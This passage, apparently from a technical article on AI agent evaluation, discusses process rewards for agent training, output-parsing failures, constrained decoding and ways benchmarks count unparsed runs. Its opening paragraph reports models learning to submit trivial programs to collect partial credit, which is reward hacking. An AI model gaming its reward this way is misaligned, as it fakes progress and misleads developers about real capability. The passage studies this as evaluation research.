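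Even on solvable tasks, the guarantee doesn't mean training will find the best policy. The reward that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried has the same two properties: a correct program always earned more than a wrong one, and a model that solved every problem would have earned the maximum. The models still learned to submit trivial programs, because they were far from solving every problem and could easily earn the 0.2.

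### Process rewards that raised success rates

In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the benefit of partial credit depended on where in the run it went. They compared three rewards on Qwen3.5 models of different sizes and measured the share of unseen tasks that each trained agent completed in full, averaged over three training runs:

| Reward | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
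| Final progress added to the attempt's score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Progress also credited to the turn that made it | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Adding final progress to the score made little consistent difference. The larger gains came from rerunning the checks after every turn and rewarding each turn for the change in their results. This advantage was smaller for the largest model, where the best of the other outcome-only methods reached 78.5%.

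Under this scheme, an agent earns no progress credit for actions that leave the checks unchanged, such as reading another record. The judge in the video-editing study, by contrast, could reward each new piece of information. An agent that undoes a correct change loses the credit for it, so it cannot gain extra credit by making the change again.

Many training methods discount later rewards, for instance by 5% per turn, so longer runs get less credit for the same result. That seemingly minor discount lowered the 9B agent's success rate from 78.2% to 68.2%. On hard tasks, the agent averaged 24 turns instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. The discount in effect made brevity part of the blended score, and the agent skipped steps that the tasks required.

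Training on two incomplete rewards together can work better than training on either alone. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make chains of travel-booking calls. One reward measured the quality of each call, and the other measured whether the required functions came in the right order. The share of turns that the agent completed without an earlier failure was 37.5% before training. It fell to 32.2% with the call reward alone, stayed at 37.5% with the order reward alone, and rose to 52.1% with both.

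When trained with only the call reward, the agent made nearly perfect individual calls but stopped coordinating them. This is unsurprising because the reward averages over only the calls the agent makes, so one perfect call followed by nothing gets full marks. The order reward requires the missing steps but ignores their arguments. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested on the same 100 queries in this comparison, so it shows how the rewards interact rather than how much an agent would improve on new tasks. With synthetic training data and 1,000 separate test queries, the combined reward raised the same measure only from 34.4% to 36.4%.

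Judges can also provide useful process rewards if they check the work. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built a judge for data-analysis agents that runs its own code to verify each step. This lets it catch code that runs without an error but computes the wrong thing. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for a mistake that ruins the analysis, and 0.5 for one that the agent can recover from, such as guessing a column name and getting an error message. The training reward is

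0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × average step rating

The true outcome replaces the last step's rating whenever the two differ. If the outcome is 1 or 0, every success therefore scores above 0.5 and every failure below it. Because the ratings are averaged, an extra step raises the reward only if its rating is above the average so far.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 78.7% of the questions in DABench and 64.8% of those in TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks. It did better on both than the same model trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only version stopped improving after about 200 training steps, when its outputs had become less varied. With the process reward, the outputs stayed more varied and the training reward kept rising, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign of more thorough exploration. The benchmark results are better evidence of improvement than the reward curve,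 because half of that reward comes from the step ratings. In the video-editing study, such ratings rose while the finished work got worse.

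## How correct work is lost when an output cannot be parsed

All the scores discussed so far depend on the grading program being able to read the agent's output. If it can't, correct and complete work usually scores zero, the same as an empty reply, although benchmarks differ in how they average such runs.

### Faults in the order a parser meets them

An agent that must return structured data usually receives a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the required fields, the type of each value and any limits on it. Suppose the schema for the ledger task requires the three fields from the first section, and an `entry_id` made up of a capital letter, a hyphen and four digits. In each case below, the agent has posted the right correction, but a strict parser, which accepts only output that matches the schema exactly, rejects the output.

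| Fault | What reaches the parser |
|---|---|
| No final output | (nothing) |
| Truncated output | `{"entry_id": "J-2207", "amount": -63.00, "closing_ba` |
| Prose around valid JSON | `The entry is posted: {"entry_id": "J-2207", "amount": -63.00, "closing_balance": 5238.00}` |
| Markdown fence around valid JSON | `` ```json {"entry_id": "J-2207", "amount": -63.00, "closing_balance": 5238.00} ``` `` |
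| Invalid syntax (comma before the last bracket) | `{"entry_id": "J-2207", "amount": -63.00, "closing_balance": 5238.00,}` |
| Renamed field | `{"entry_id": "J-2207", "amount": -63.00, "balance": 5238.00}` |
| Value that breaks a rule (no hyphen) | `{"entry_id": "J2207", "amount": -63.00, "closing_balance": 5238.00}` |

An agent gives no final output if it runs out of steps, time or tokens before finishing. *STARGAZER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents measurements of a star's motion and asked them to work out which planets orbit it. Each run had limits on tokens, time and the number of submissions. On the hardest of three task groups, all eight models hit a limit in more than 92% of their runs. A run that hits a limit keeps the score of its best submission, but only if it made one.

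Liu and colleagues also gave four of the models written tips, including advice to submit a rough solution early and refine it later. On the easiest tasks, the pass rate rose from 71.7% to 100% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and from 26.7% to 48.3% for Qwen-3.5-Plus, but fell from 80.0% to 74.6% for GPT-5.3-codex. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to runs that now produced a submission before the budget ran out. Other tips covered the analysis itself, so the effect of early submission alone is unknown.

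A harness can also prevent some of this loss. In *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about power systems, the harness switches off the tools when the time or tool calls run out, and then prompts the model for its best JSON answer from the evidence it already has.

Truncation occurs when a length limit cuts off a reply in the middle of a structured object. Sometimes the answer is long, but a model can also reach the limit by repeating itself. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, asked seven small models to extract facts from clinical notes. When their script found no structured object in a reply, the usual reason was endless repetition.

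Markdown fences and introductory sentences are habits from chat. A fence is a pair of three-backtick markers that makes a chat window display the text between them as code. A person would hardly notice it, but a program that expects the reply to start with a bracket stops at the first backtick. *PowerBench* counts a fence as a format failure but normally gives the model one chance to correct it.

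Syntax errors depend on both the content and the format. The models that Neveditsin and colleagues tested often wrote blood pressures such as 128/68 without the quotation marks that JSON requires around text. When the prompt asked for any medically relevant information, a standard parser could read 100% of Phi-4's outputs in JSON but only 44.9% in YAML, another common data format. The same model would therefore look reliable or unreliable on the same notes depending on the format evaluators chose.

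### Malformed tool calls during a run

Unlike a malformed final answer, a malformed tool call usually only uses up some of the agent's steps, and it worsens the result only if the agent runs out of them.

Agents in *STARGAZER* submit answers through a tool call and may make three to ten submissions, depending on the task's difficulty. Qwen-3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 often wrote malformed JSON in these calls. The harness tried to repair trailing commas, unquoted field names and cut-off brackets, but Liu and colleagues report that "a substantial fraction" of the malformed outputs remained unreadable and used up steps without advancing the analysis. On the easiest tasks, the two models finished within the limits in 25.0% and 13.3% of their runs, compared with 88.3% for GPT-5.3-codex. Runs can also reach the limits because of unproductive analysis, so these figures don't show how much of the difference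 comes from formatting.

Some harnesses end the run sooner. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.3-70B sometimes added an unmatched closing brace to its tool calls. The model's host rejected these calls, the agent software ran out of retries, and none of ten runs finished.

When an agent is allowed many errors, failed calls may barely affect its success rate. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma-4-31B at 16 bits per weight with a version compressed to 4 bits, using telephone-support tasks in which a run ends after ten failed calls. The share of calls to tools outside the agent's list rose from 19.5% to 38.3% with compression, but the success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. If only runs with at most two failed calls count as successes, the gap between the versions grows from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points. These calls could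 be parsed but named tools the agent didn't have. Malformed calls would count toward the same kind of limit in any harness that treats them as errors.

*PruneTIR* (2026) found that a model that fails to fix a faulty tool call within a few turns is unlikely to fix it with more attempts. Some runs reach the turn limit without an answer.

The harness can also damage a correct call. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its command tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences (backslash codes for special characters) or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong command ran without an error message in 80.7% of cases. When judged from transcripts, 95.1% of the failures in these sessions were attributed to the model, although the software between the model and the shell had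 caused more than half of them.

### When one fault conceals another

Fixing the format of an answer does not always make it acceptable. In one *STARGAZER* run, GPT-5-mini's first submission gave an orbital angle in the wrong format, and the resulting curve was far from the data. After the agent fixed the angle, the curve fitted well, but the submission described only two of the three planets. The agent used all ten of its submissions without solving the task.

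In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured how often a visible format fault hides another. He tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on questions about general knowledge and company finances. In each run, the model identified the people and things in the question, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer. Each of these three stages had its own schema. The prompt included the full schema and an instruction to return only JSON, without code fences. The Python library Pydantic then checked the reply against the schema.

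Across 3,997 attempts, 1,126 replies failed this check. Verma's classifier gives each failure one main label. It first searches the raw text for a Markdown code fence, prose before the JSON, or a copy of the schema in place of an answer. If it finds none of these, it bases the label on the error Pydantic reported.

| Main label | Failures |
|---|---|
| Markdown fence | 681 |
| Text or list of the wrong length | 263 |
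| Identifier that breaks the required pattern | 126 |
| Copy of the schema instead of an answer | 38 |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 |
| Value outside a fixed list of options | 8 |
| Unreadable JSON | 1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of these failures, so the table describes that model more than language models in general. The single unreadable reply came from Claude Sonnet 5 and was empty. The model had used all 4,096 tokens it was allowed, apparently before writing any of its answer.

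When Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced replies and checked the contents again, only 48.0% passed. Of the other 354, 327 contained a text or list of the wrong length, 26 had a faulty identifier and one lacked a field. Removing the fence fixed 90.2% of Sonnet 5's fenced replies but only 45.3% of those from Haiku 4.5, the only other model that used fences.

Many of the rejected values were only slightly outside a limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote eight notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma rechecked all 178 of that model's stored outputs with higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. Pattern rules can also reject a sensible value. One model, asked for the identifier of something whose name is a street address, returned `888_7th_avenue`, which failed because identifiers had to start with a letter.

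### How a retry loop repairs an output

Verma's software gives a failed reply up to three more chances:

1. The model receives the schema and the task, and replies.
2. Pydantic checks the reply, and the stage is complete if it passes.
3. If it fails, the software adds the reply and the error message to the conversation and asks the model to try again.

With this retry loop, 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages. Every retry included the error message, so the experiment can't show whether the message helped or whether a second attempt alone would have been enough.

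All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first replies began with a code fence, despite the instruction not to use one. After one error message, 240 second replies passed, and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt onwards, no replies had fences, and all remaining failures were due to length.

In 24 cases, Haiku used all four attempts without passing. In 23 of them, the sequence was the same:

| Attempt | Reply | Error message |
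|---|---|---|
| 1 | fenced, and a field over its limit | not valid JSON |
| 2 | fenced, and a field over its limit | not valid JSON |
| 3 | no fence, a field over its limit | field too long |
| 4 | no fence, a field over its limit | no attempts left |

The same field was too long from the start, but this error first appeared in the retry message before the model's last attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence first and reporting any remaining fault. This would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages, but he did not test whether more repairs would succeed.

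Hidden faults can also make a change of prompt look harmful. When Verma added examples of right and wrong formatting to Haiku's prompt, the share of attempts with a fence fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, while the share labelled as length failures rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. This rise doesn't show that the model became more long-winded, because the share with a length fault, including those hidden by fences, was 37.8% before and 36.9% after. The prompts ran on different mixes of questions, so even these figures are weak evidence of which prompt is better.

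Verma tested whether replies fit the schema but not whether their contents were correct, so the number of right answers lost to fences in his study is unknown.

### The same outputs under two parsers

In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) did compare the contents with known answers. They trained TinyLlama-1.1B, a very small model, on 450 labelled entries from security logs and tested it on 50 others. For each entry, the model had to name the type of threat and its severity in labelled lines of text.

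The training examples used the label `THREAT_TYPE:`, but the model wrote `Threat Type:`. The strict parser ignored capitalization but did not treat a space as an underscore, so it discarded every threat prediction without an error message, and the evaluation counted them all as wrong. The lenient parser accepted a space, a hyphen or an underscore in the label.

| Field | Strict parser | Lenient parser |
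|---|---|---|
| Threat type | 0% correct | 76% correct |
| Severity | 58% correct | 58% correct |

Severity is a control because its label, `Severity:`, differs from the expected `SEVERITY:` only in capitalization, so both parsers could read it. If the model had produced different outputs for the two tests, or if the lenient parser gave credit indiscriminately, the severity score would probably have changed too. It stayed at 58%, which suggests that the other field's label caused the 0%.

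The control does not cover every difference between the parsers. The lenient parser also converts detailed threat names into 13 broad categories, so "sql injection - union" counts as SQL injection. Some of the 76% may depend on this conversion and not on the label alone. Garware and Zisad required the right category's keyword to appear in the model's text, but they did not measure how often the lenient parser accepted a wrong answer.

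The experiment used one small model and 50 log entries, so it can't be used to estimate how common such losses are. The 76% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 86%, but chance can't explain a change from 0 to 38 correct answers on identical outputs. The parser also changes how the model compares with others. Claude Sonnet, without special training, named the right threat in 88% of the entries under the lenient rules, 12 points more than the small model. With the small model's strict score of 0, the gap would have looked like 88 points.

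### Longer outputs fail more often

The ledger task needs three fields, but business documents can require hundreds. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 35 PDF documents and asked them to fill in a schema for each. Of the 210 outputs, 107 were valid, meaning that a program could parse them and they matched the schema.

| Documents | Fields in the schema | Tokens in the correct JSON | Valid outputs |
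|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 883 | 40 of 60 |
| Résumés | 31 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 |
| Sports results | 12 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 |
| Company reports | 369 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 |

All 20 failures on credit agreements came from the two Claude models, whose interface rejected such long PDFs. The other four models produced valid JSON for all ten agreements, so the shortest outputs were also the most reliable. GPT-5 was one of these four, but it produced valid JSON for none of the six research papers, whose schema is nearly as small but whose reference lists can exceed a hundred entries.

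Length can't be the whole explanation, because the company reports and research papers need about the same number of tokens by this count but have very different results. By a second count in the paper, the company reports need only about 2,900 tokens each, which would make their 369 fields the more likely cause. The study covers only five kinds of document, so it can't separate the effects of output length and number of fields. Nesting seems to matter less, since the sports results have the most deeply nested schema but the second-highest share of valid outputs, behind the readable credit agreements.

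Of the 103 invalid outputs, 41 were empty, 31 had a trailing comma, 20 came from rejected PDFs, 9 were truncated objects and 2 came from inputs that were too long for the model. A script could easily remove the trailing commas, but 20 of those 31 failures were in the company reports, where nobody has checked how much of the content was right.

### Constrained decoding

Developers can also prevent many format faults with constrained decoding. A language model generates text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a given grammar before the model picks one.

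For the ledger task, the software would first turn the schema into a grammar that defines what may follow at each point. The first token has to open the object, which rules out code fences and introductory sentences. The model can use only the three field names in the schema, so it can't write `closing_balence`. After `"amount":` it can write a minus sign or a digit but not a quotation mark, because the schema requires a number. Some software can also enforce patterns and length limits.

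Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested the method on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, giving each model 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt. The models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constraints and on all 14 with them, using either of two common tools, Outlines and XGrammar. Two models that had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, wrote correct numbers under constraints. The test was small, with only eight invalid outputs to fix in total, but the method should guarantee this result when the software supports the whole schema and the model has enough tokens to finish its output.

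In practice, neither condition always holds. Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with the constrained modes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer, and the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. These modes support only some kinds of schema, and all three companies' systems rejected the résumé schema. That alone eliminated 26 outputs that had been valid when the schema was just text in the prompt. There were still no valid outputs for the company reports.

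The effect on accuracy was mixed. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, while GPT-5's share on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar competes with attention to the document, but did not test this.

Constrained decoding doesn't help if an agent runs out of steps before it answers, and a length limit can still cut off an otherwise valid object. Constrained decoding also can't enforce rules that a schema can't express. Verma's schemas, for example, required a confidence of "high" to go with a number above 0.8. A separate program has to check such a rule after the model finishes.

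### Valid JSON with wrong values

In the ledger task, −36.00 and −63.00 are both valid numbers, so a grammar or parser will accept either one, even if it is wrong. Chavan gives two examples of this problem from a task that required a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search tool, with or without constraints, and its output was valid because the schema required only one call. Llama-3.2-1B, under constraints, made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the grader checked only whether the required fields were present.

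Larger models also produce valid JSON with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. All of them produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema during decoding changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points in a test of three models on 115 items.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that adding a schema for tool calls did not help models that already wrote valid calls. The Llama and Mistral models it tested always wrote valid calls, and the schema changed the share of calls with the right function and arguments by 0.0 points.

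A low score on valid output can also reflect a strict grader. In *ExtractBench*, 90% of the outputs for sports results were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Many of those fields hold whole lists of athletes, and a list could fail because of how the model arranged it, even when most of its values were correct.

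## How unparsed outputs are counted, and what each choice hides

When a parser can't read an agent's output, the evaluators don't know whether the agent's work was right. They can count the run as a failure, leave it out, put it in a separate category, or ask the agent again. These choices can produce different scores and rankings for the same runs and parser.

### Two rates and their product

Suppose an agent attempts a tasks, the parser can read r of the outputs, and k of those are correct. The parse rate is r / a and the conditional accuracy is k / r. Their product is the effective success rate:

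effective success rate = (r / a) × (k / r) = k / a

Conditional accuracy alone does not measure how many tasks the agent finished. If an agent produces 10 readable outputs in 100 attempts and all 10 are correct, its conditional accuracy is 100% but its effective success rate is 10%.

Two hypothetical agents, P and Q, show how this affects a ranking. The parser can read all of P's outputs, and 60% of them are correct. It can read only 75% of Q's, but 72% of those are correct.

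| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | 100% | 75% |
| Conditional accuracy | 60% | 72% |
| Effective success rate | 60% | 54% |

In 100 attempts, agent Q gives 54 correct answers, 21 wrong ones and 25 unparsed outputs that nobody has graded. If the evaluators leave out the unparsed runs, Q's success rate is 72%, which is 12 points above agent P's. If they count those runs as failures, Q's rate is 54%, which is 6 points below P's.

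### Estimating the score behind the format

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, tried to recover what a model would have scored if its format had not mattered. They used four quantities:

| Quantity | Definition | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Format-following rate | share of all answers in the required format | 75% |
| Score under the format | share of all answers that are correct and in the format | 54% |
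| True score | share of all answers that a perfect parser would find correct | unknown |
| Estimated true score | score under the format / format-following rate | 72% |

If the parser reads exactly the answers that follow the format, the format-following rate equals the parse rate. Dividing the effective success rate by it then gives the conditional accuracy, which is the same as leaving out the unparsed runs.

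One of their experiments resembles the comparison of P and Q. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model of early 2024, answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and had to put its final answer in bold. One prompt asked for the answer without an explanation, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Prompt | In the format | Correct and in the format | Estimated true score |
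|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 98.8% | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| Step by step | 64.1% | 48.6% | 75.9% |

Step-by-step reasoning looks 8 points better on the estimate but 18 points worse on the score under the format. The format check rejects replies with extra bold markers, so a reply that also bolds a heading fails even if its answer is correct. This may explain why so many of the longer replies failed.

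The estimate is only right if unparsed answers are correct as often as parsed ones. Write f for the parse rate, c for the accuracy of parsed answers and u for the accuracy that a perfect parser would find among the rest. The true score is f × c + (1 − f) × u, so the error of the estimate is

c − true score = (1 − f) × (c − u)

For example, if u is 40% for agent Q, the estimate is too high by 0.25 × (0.72 − 0.40) = 0.08, so the true score is 64%.

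The assumption usually fails when tasks differ in difficulty. A hard task often takes more steps and needs a longer answer, so the agent is more likely both to make mistakes and to run out of time or tokens. Suppose half of Q's tasks are easy. The parser can read all of the easy outputs, of which 90% are correct, but only half of the hard ones, of which 36% are correct. This gives Q's parse rate of 75% and its conditional accuracy of 72%. If unreadable hard outputs are correct as often as readable hard ones, Q's true score is (90% + 36%) / 2 = 63%. The 72% estimate is then 9 points too high, even though format failures were random within each group.

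An evaluation can also make the opposite error and miss correct answers. In Garware and Zisad's security-log experiment, the strict parser could read none of the small model's threat labels, although most were correct.

Do and colleagues proposed a test of whether an estimate is reliable. It requires

format-following rate ≥ 1 / (1 + n × (ε / (t × s))²)

where n is the number of tasks, s is the standard deviation of the scores among answers in the format, t is a constant of about 2 for the usual 95% confidence, and ε is the tolerated error, which they set at 5 percentage points. In their experiments, 78.3% of the estimates passed.

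With 200 tasks, Q would need a rate of about 61%, so its estimate of 72% would pass. With 1,000 tasks, it would need only about 24%. The requirement falls because the test covers only sampling error, which shrinks as tasks are added, and not the difference between parsed and unparsed answers, which doesn't. The proof assumes that the answers in the format are an unbiased sample of all answers, which evaluators can't know when they can't read the others.

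When very few answers are readable, a model's estimated true score can vary widely. Mistral-7B, an older open model, had to put its MMLU answers in triple quotation marks. When it answered without an explanation, 0.03% of its replies followed the format and its estimated true score was 100%. When it reasoned step by step, 0.12% followed the format and the estimate was 8.33%, which is what one correct answer in twelve would give.

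Some of the paper's averages include such estimates. Across two tests, Mistral-7B averaged 58.69% when it had to answer with an option's letter and 4.22% when it had to write out the option's text. But on average only 1.46% of its replies in the second case followed the format. The estimate is zero by definition when no reply follows the format, so the 4.22% also mixes two ways of counting and is very weak evidence that the model knew less when it had to write out the text.

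The choice of how to count unreadable answers also affects the paper's best-known number. Do and colleagues define format bias as the variance of a model's estimated true scores across formats, and they report that fine-tuning reduced it for ChatGPT from 235.33 to 0.71 across seven ways of marking the answer. But 235.33 is the variance of the measured scores, which count unreadable answers as wrong. The variance of the estimated true scores is about 61. The standard deviation across formats is therefore about 15 points for the measured scores and 8 for the estimated ones. After fine-tuning, 99.58% of ChatGPT's answers followed the format, so the two counts could hardly differ.

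### Bounds that need no assumption

Evaluators can avoid guessing u by trying its extreme values. If every unparsed answer was wrong, the true score equals the effective success rate. If every one was right, it is higher by the unparsed share:

f × c ≤ true score ≤ f × c + (1 − f)

P's true score is 60%, because the parser read all of its outputs. Q's is between 54% and 79%, so we can't tell from these runs which agent did more correct work. Q did more if over 24% of its unparsed outputs were correct, because 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.60.

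The width of the range equals the unparsed share. Adding more tasks doesn't narrow it, but using a better parser or having a person read a sample of the rejected outputs does. In the ChatGPT experiment, the true score lies between 66.6% and 67.8% without an explanation and between 48.6% and 84.5% with step-by-step reasoning. The data are therefore compatible with either a large benefit or a large loss from reasoning.

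These bounds assume the parsed outputs were graded correctly, and they don't include sampling error. They also measure the quality of the agent's work, including work in outputs that couldn't be parsed. For a user whose software would reject the same outputs, Q's score is 54%, however good the rest of its work was.

If one agent's lower bound is above another's upper bound, its true score is higher. When every parse rate is above 99%, a lead of more than one percentage point guarantees this.

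### Counting unparsed runs as failures

The simplest policy gives every missing or unreadable output a zero. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, July 2026), which is unrelated to the earlier benchmark of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues, uses this rule. It tests 14 systems on 370 business documents, each with a schema to fill in, and scores every document by how many values are right. A system that rejects the schema, stops with an error or returns no JSON object gets zero for the document "rather than being dropped".

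This keeps every system's average on the same 370 documents. It also means that a system can't improve its score by refusing difficult work. Leaving out the missing outputs instead gives the following results for the six highest-ranked systems:

| System | Documents returned | Missing counted as zero | Missing left out | Range without assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 370 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
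| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 370 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 352 | 90.4 | 95.0 | 90.4 to 95.3 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 369 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.5 to 89.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 353 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 87.3 to 91.9 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 336 | 87.1 | 95.9 | 87.1 to 96.3 |

Claude Code moves from sixth place to first when missing outputs are excluded. The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, so counting missing outputs against a system happens to favour its own product. That is still the better rule here, because the missing documents are not a random sample. Nearly all of Claude Code's 34 missing outputs appear to belong to a group of 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields. The two systems that returned every output, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus and Codex, scored lower on this group (89.4 and 90.3) than on the rest.

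Dropping the whole group for every system is a fairer way to set the missing documents aside. On the other 335 documents, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus scores about 96.2, Claude Code 95.1 and Codex 93.9. These figures could be more useful to a customer with short schemas than either column of the table.

Scoring a missing output as zero hides why it is missing. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for 43 documents, 42 of them because of limits on the size of the input, output or schema. Datalab, a document-extraction service, returned nothing for 23, all because of timeouts. Gemini's failures wouldn't affect someone who uses small schemas, and some of Datalab's might disappear with a longer time limit, but both kinds of failure lower the average in the same way.

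Under the zero rule, a missing output can also score lower than a useless one. This benchmark treats omitted fields as blank and gives credit for a blank wherever the document has no value, so an empty JSON object, `{}`, would score above zero on any form with blank fields. A developer could therefore raise a system's score by replacing every error message with `{}`.

Some zero scores are the evaluators' fault. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to work on tasks from 18 existing benchmarks for a set length of time. Under each benchmark's own grader, 56 of the 1,991 runs scored zero because they left nothing to grade. In some of these runs the agent saved no answer, while in others the answer was lost when the run ended, which may have nothing to do with the agent.

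*WildClawBench* accounts for 24 of the 56 zeros. Its 84 scored runs average about 49%, or about 69% with those zeros excluded. Readers can't tell from the 49% whether the agents did mediocre work throughout or good work that often went missing.

The same evaluators caught another problem before publication. On *ProgramBench*, where agents rebuild a program from scratch, 14 of 47 submissions first scored zero because they failed to build. The evaluators' own software had dated every file 1 January 1970, and a Python packaging tool that many of the agents used rejects files from before 1980. The evaluators changed the dates and regraded the submissions. If they hadn't looked into the zeros, the 14 programs would have counted as agent failures.

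Counting unparsed runs as failures does little harm when there are few of them, or when the user's own software would reject the same outputs. This rule is also hard to manipulate, because nobody has to judge what caused each failure.

### Leaving unparsed runs out

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of simple arithmetic, such as sums and sorting. Its parser looks first for an answer in the required box, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then for the output of a code block. If these all fail, it takes a plausible number from the last lines of the reply.

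In a manual check of 500 replies, this procedure failed on 1.3%. Of those failures, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were pathological outputs such as endless repetition. Srivastava and colleagues exclude such replies from accuracy on the grounds that they are "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations". That would normally be a reason to count them as wrong, since a model that endlessly repeats one character when asked for a sum has failed at the task. Their pipeline's pseudocode appears to count every reply in the total, so it isn't clear which rule produced the published scores.

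With 1.3% of outputs unparsed, the choice of how to count them can change an average score by at most 1.3 points. That is small compared with most differences between the models, whose scores range from 16% to 90%, but larger than the 0.35 points by which GPT-4.1-mini beat GPT-4.1. The overall failure rate can also hide large differences between models. If all 53 models produced the same number of outputs, a rate of 1.3% could mean that one model failed 69% of the time and the rest never did. Failures are unlikely to be spread evenly, because endless repetition and very long replies are typical of particular models.

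When a reply stops partway through its reasoning, the last stage of this parser may pick up an intermediate number and grade it as the answer. A strict parser would reject the same reply, and conditional accuracy would then exclude it. On the same outputs, the lenient parser therefore has a higher parse rate but may have a lower conditional accuracy. The effective success rate doesn't have this problem, because it counts the reply as a failure either way.

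Sometimes the treatment of unparsed answers hardly matters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the programming interface that developers use and the ordinary chat website. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the programming interface.

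Formatting differences could easily have caused this 3.4-point gap, since chat websites add Markdown and citations. Wang and colleagues reduced the website replies to plain text and put both sets of replies through the same extraction software, which used a language model when simple patterns found nothing. It extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies. Even if the remaining 0.1% all came from the chat websites, they would be about 0.2% of the replies there, so counting them differently couldn't explain the gap. However, the 99.9% covers only "qualifying runs".

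Leaving runs out is reasonable when the cause of the failure is unrelated to both the agent and the task, such as a power cut in the evaluators' data centre. Even then, repeating the runs or dropping the same tasks for every agent is safer. Otherwise, leaving runs out most helps the agent that fails to answer the largest number of hard tasks.

### Keeping a separate category

Evaluators can also report three outcomes instead of two. Agent Q's result would then be 54% correct, 21% wrong and 25% unknown, which is enough to calculate every score above. This hides the least, as long as the three numbers are reported together. A leaderboard that ranks agents by one number still has to choose how to count the unknown runs.

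*AgentTime* has such a category beside its zeros. Of its 1,991 runs, 1,911 have a grade from the benchmark's own grader and 56 count as zero, so the other 24 have no score at all. The main results table gives the number of scored runs next to each average, and on *PaperBench*, where agents try to reproduce research papers, this makes a large difference:

| Agent | Runs with a score | Average of those runs | Possible average over all nine runs |
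|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 9 | 40.1% | 17.8% to 73.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7 of 9 | 35.1% | 27.3% to 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 9 | 31.8% | 31.8% |

Astra has the highest average and Sol the lowest, but the ranges are consistent with any order of the three, even before accounting for the small number of runs.

For their overall comparison, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used only the 604 combinations of task and requested time for which all three agents had a score. This is clearly better than leaving out each agent's own missing runs, because every agent's average covers the same tasks. But the result applies only to tasks with no missing scores, which may be easier than the rest.

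An "unknown" category can also combine runs that have no grade for different reasons. A file may be lost, the grader may crash, or the agent may never answer, but only the last is clearly the agent's failure. *AgentTime* counts runs that left nothing to grade as zeros and uses "unknown" for the others. A benchmark that also put agents that never answered in the "unknown" category would let them avoid a zero.

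### Asking again

Many evaluations let an agent correct an unreadable output before grading it. *PowerBench* normally allows one correction, and Verma's software allows up to three. The pass rate after corrections can be much higher than the pass rate for single replies. Nearly all of Verma's runs eventually passed, although more than a quarter of the replies failed. Someone who pays for every reply, or whose software makes only one request, needs the failure rate for single replies.

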